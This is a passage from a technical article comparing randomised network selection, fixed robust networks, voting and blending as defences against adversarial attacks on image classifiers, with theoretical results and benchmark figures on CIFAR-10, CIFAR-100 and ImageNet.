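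A defender who uses the combined score gains nothing from the draw. If α is the attack share as a fraction, the draw scores 75 − 50α. This is the average of the last two classifiers' scores, 100 − 100α and 50, so at every attack share at least one of them scores at least as well as the draw.

### When a fixed rule does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for every task with two categories, showing that some fixed rule is at least as robust as the draw. Each threshold from 0 to 1 defines a fixed rule, which answers red for an input whenever the draw's probability of answering red is above that threshold. The draw's error rate under attack is at least the average of these rules' error rates over all thresholds. At least one rule must do no worse than that average, and so no worse than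 the draw.

In the three-point example, random selection outputs red half the time at each outer point and never at the middle one. Setting a threshold below ½ on the probability of red gives a classifier that outputs red at both outer points, and a higher threshold gives one that always outputs blue. These two classifiers have accuracies under attack of 0% and 50%, which average to 25%, the same as random selection's.

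Clean errors average in the same way, because a clean input is a case where the attacker can't change anything. The argument therefore extends to the combined score at any α, but not to matching both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at once. Random selection can therefore still be better when a minimum clean accuracy is required.

If every network is equally likely to be selected, the defender has only as many voting rules to test as networks. A spam filter with three networks could block a message if at least one flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. To apply any of these rules, the defender has to run all three networks on every message, whereas random selection requires running only one.

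If the defender can't build or run such a rule, the draw has to beat only the individual networks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for this case, where "average" means weighted by the selection probabilities:

error rate of the draw = average error rate of its networks − average matching penny gap.

All error rates here are measured under attack. The matching penny gap for an input is the total probability of the networks that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest total probability of networks that a single change can fool. For L and R, the gap is 100 − 50 = 50 points on blue inputs and zero on red ones. The average gap is 25 points, which is the entire gain from random selection.

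Random selection beats the best network under attack only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average network's error rate and the best network's. This extends Dbouk and Shanbhag's two-network condition to any number of networks. The gap is zero when the networks' boundaries are parallel, because a change that fools the more robust network also fools the less robust one. Networks that differ only in how conservatively the same boundary is placed are therefore poor choices to combine.

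### Why an attacker's costs change the answer

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, seem to contradict this. They prove that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture does better, also with two categories. But their attacker pays a penalty for each altered input, or for the size of the change. (They also assume that any input can occur with either label.)

Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an error and loses 0.2 by altering an input. The defender starts with one classifier, works out the attacker's best response to it, and adds a second classifier that handles this attack as well as possible. If the defender draws the second classifier 10% of the time, an attack that fools only that classifier gains 0.1 on average, which is less than the 0.2 lost by altering the input, so the attacker won't use it. An attack that fools only the original classifier now gains 0.9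 on average instead of 1.

The same effect deterred the spammer in Biggio and colleagues' 2008 example. It disappears when attacks carry no penalty, and Pinot and colleagues show that a fixed classifier can then be the defender's best choice. Their theorem also gives no minimum size for the gain. It measures the gain by the attacker's payoff after penalties, so a defender who cares only about errors may gain less than the theorem suggests.

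Pinot and colleagues used this theorem to design BAT, a two-network defence. On CIFAR-10, they reported 80% clean accuracy for BAT and 83% for one adversarially trained network, but accuracy under a gradient attack appeared to rise from 42% to 55% with BAT. This kind of gain disappeared when Dbouk and Shanbhag retested BAT with ARC.

### More than two categories

With three or more categories, choosing a classifier at random can give higher accuracy under attack than any fixed classifier, even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally common inputs in a ring, each from a different category. The attacker can change any two neighbours into the same altered input, but can't do this to inputs further apart. A fixed classifier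 has to give that altered input a single label, so it can protect only one of each pair of neighbours, and at most two of the five inputs. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 40%, while the best randomised classifier reaches 50%.

Two networks are enough to reach that 50%. Network A labels each shared input with the category of its clockwise neighbour, and network B uses the anticlockwise one. The attacker can fool either network on all five inputs, but no single change fools both, so choosing between them with equal probability gives the right answer half the time. If neighbours are further apart than the attacker can move an input, both networks can also label all five clean inputs correctly. Random selection is then 10 percentage points more accurate under attack than the best fixed classifier, with no loss of clean accuracy.

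This can't happen with two categories, because neighbours in the ring would have to alternate between them. The ring would then have an even number of inputs, and a fixed classifier could protect every other input, which also gives 50%. With more categories, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct cases in which the draw's advantage over the best fixed classifier approaches 50 percentage points.

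These cases all require inputs from different categories that the attacker can make identical. Without such inputs, a fixed classifier can in principle label every attacked input correctly. They are probably rare among photographs when the permitted changes are too small to see. The case for random selection then depends on the limits of the networks people can train and run in practice.

The results differ mainly in which fixed classifiers the draw competes with and whether attacks cost anything.

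| Result | Categories | Fixed classifiers the draw has to beat | Attacker | Does the draw do better under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meunier and colleagues, three points | 2 | L and R | Attacks free | Yes, 25% against 0% |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Includes every threshold rule | Attacks free | No |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | Any with a continuous score | Pays to alter inputs | Yes, on the attacker's payoff after penalties |
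| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2025 | 3 or more | Any | Attacks free | In some cases |

### One robust network

Adversarially trained networks have improved enough to be a serious alternative to random selection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of them, the newest from 2024, with ordinary networks. These 186 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

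The next table compares the most robust network in each category of the leaderboard with the most accurate ordinary one. The last column applies the break-even rule, assuming that the ordinary network has 0% accuracy under attack, as Pinot and colleagues found for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Images and permitted change | Best ordinary network, clean | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, under attack | Robust network is better when α exceeds |
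|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) size up to 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, each colour value by up to 4 out of 255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.4% |

The loss in clean accuracy ranges from 4 to 21 points, partly because the networks differ in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of identical design, the average loss was 7.9 points for the type of attack in the first row, 4.0 for the type in the second, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker robust networks. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

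The average clean accuracy of newly published robust networks on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. A mixture that compared well with the single networks of its time may therefore compare poorly with newer ones. GaME's 2022 mixture, which draws one classifier per image, had 86.0% clean accuracy and 56.4% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best single network in the table had 93.6% and 75.3%. The attacks and test images differ, but both gaps are large.

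The defender could add that network to the mixture, but GaME's 2025 results suggest that this would help little unless the attacker chooses the attack separately for each image.

Drawing at random between the ordinary network and the robust one adds little to the score. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem, the only mix worth testing is an equal draw. In the best case for the defender, no single change fools both CIFAR-10 networks in the first row, and the equal draw has 96.6% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack. It would then be the best choice when α is between 5.6% and 10.4%, but by less than one point. Any change that fools both networks makes this advantage smaller.

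### Votes and blends

Voting can be better or worse than random selection, depending on how well the individual networks withstand the attack. In one MTDeep comparison, a majority vote had about 14% accuracy under one type of attack, and random selection had 26.8%. This comparison is narrow because, at accuracies that low, most of the networks are usually wrong. The majority vote is then wrong even when some networks are right, while random selection can still pick one of those networks.

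The MNIST tables show how the ranking can reverse. These figures are calculated for the three networks, assuming their errors are independent.

| Networks and attack | Accuracy of CNN, MLP and HRNN | Equal draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, attack made for the MLP | 47.5%, 2.0%, 24.1% | 24.5% | 12.4% |
| Adversarially trained networks, Carlini–Wagner | 80.0%, 90.0%, 60.0% | 76.7% | 87.6% |

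The vote halves the accuracy of the ordinary networks but raises that of the adversarially trained ones by 11 points. It would beat the best random mix of the adversarially trained networks, at 83.8%. The exact gain is uncertain because the networks' real errors overlap and the Carlini–Wagner figures come from only 20 images. An attacker who knows about the vote could also look for a change that fools two networks at once.

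Even against such an attacker, a vote weighted by the selection probabilities has at most twice the error rate of the draw. The vote can get an altered image wrong only if networks with at least half the probability get it wrong, and the draw then fails on that image at least half the time. For example, if the draw's error rate under the strongest attack is 20%, the vote's is at most 40%. In practice the vote's error rate may be much lower, because the vote is correct whenever the networks that are wrong have less than half the probability. The bound is useless once the draw's error rate reaches 50%, as it does in the MTDeep comparison.

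A vote can also replace randomness that has too many possible outcomes to list, such as noise added to the input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes drawing several samples of the randomness once, fixing them, and taking a majority vote over the classifiers they produce. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. By the same reasoning as for the weighted vote, with enough samples the fixed vote's error rate under attack is very probably less than about twice that of the original randomised classifier, and it can be much lower.

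Another option is to blend the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Unlike a random draw, a blend can reflect how confident each network is about the image. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a robust and a non-robust classifier in this way without further training. It loses the least clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 systems that Bunzel compares under the 8-out-of-255 limit. Its clean accuracy is 95.2%, which is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary network.

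That is 1.6 points above the most robust network in the table. At α = 20%, the extra clean accuracy makes up for accuracy under attack that is up to 6.5 points lower. A defender considering the blend should therefore check that its accuracy under attack is at least about 69%.

### Computing cost

A random draw runs one network per input, while a vote or a blend runs all of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the computation for recent robust averaging methods at four to five times that of a single network. One of these methods, MRBoost, is more robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design but needs about four times the computation. A larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost's robustness with similar computation, so averaging has no clear advantage over training a bigger network.

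Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method, BARRE, trains networks one after another for use in a random draw. They report that it is about as robust as MRBoost and larger adversarially trained networks, but uses a fraction of the computation per input. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a draw, because a device that can run only a small network can't use the larger network or the vote.

The saving applies only to computation per input. The defender still has to train, store and test every network, and keep them all loaded to avoid delays. If the networks differ in size, the average computation is weighted by the selection probabilities, but the longest delay comes from the slowest network. A system with a strict time limit therefore has to be able to run the slowest network within it for any input.

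### Choosing between the options

The published figures aren't directly comparable, so they can't be used to rank these options. Bunzel's figures come from running AutoAttack on single networks and blends, Rathbun and colleagues used their own attacks on a smaller set of images, and the MTDeep comparison between voting and random selection covers one type of attack. When the choice is close, only a test on the defender's own networks can settle it, using the same images for every option and attacks chosen separately for each. Suggested starting points are in the next table.

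| Situation | Option to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| α is below the break-even value for a robust network | Most accurate ordinary network | A robust network would lose more on clean inputs than it gains under attack |
| α is above that value, and attackers can try repeatedly | One robust network | Each new draw gives the attacker another chance |
| The defender can run several networks per input, and most of them usually withstand attacks | Vote | Networks that are right can outvote those that are wrong |
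| There are only two categories, and the defender can run every network | Rule requiring a minimum number of votes | Some threshold rule scores at least as well as the draw |
| The defender can run only one small network per input, and attackers get one try | Random draw between similarly robust networks | The draw may add robustness without adding computation per input |
| Clean accuracy has a floor that no robust network meets | Blend, or a draw if only one network can run per input | Both can reach levels of clean accuracy between those of the two networks |

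The break-even values in the previous table are a rough guide to the first row, but a defender should recalculate them from the networks actually available. Random selection is also more attractive when attackers must pay a fee or risk being caught each time they try.

Suppose a contract requires 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. None of the 98 robust systems reaches it, and the best ordinary network does but has almost no accuracy under attack. If the defender randomly assigns 59.3% of images to the most robust network and the rest to the ordinary one, clean accuracy is exactly 96%. Accuracy under attack is at least 44.7%, because the robust network withstands any permitted change on 75.3% of images. But if the attacker gets three tries per image, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 15.7%.
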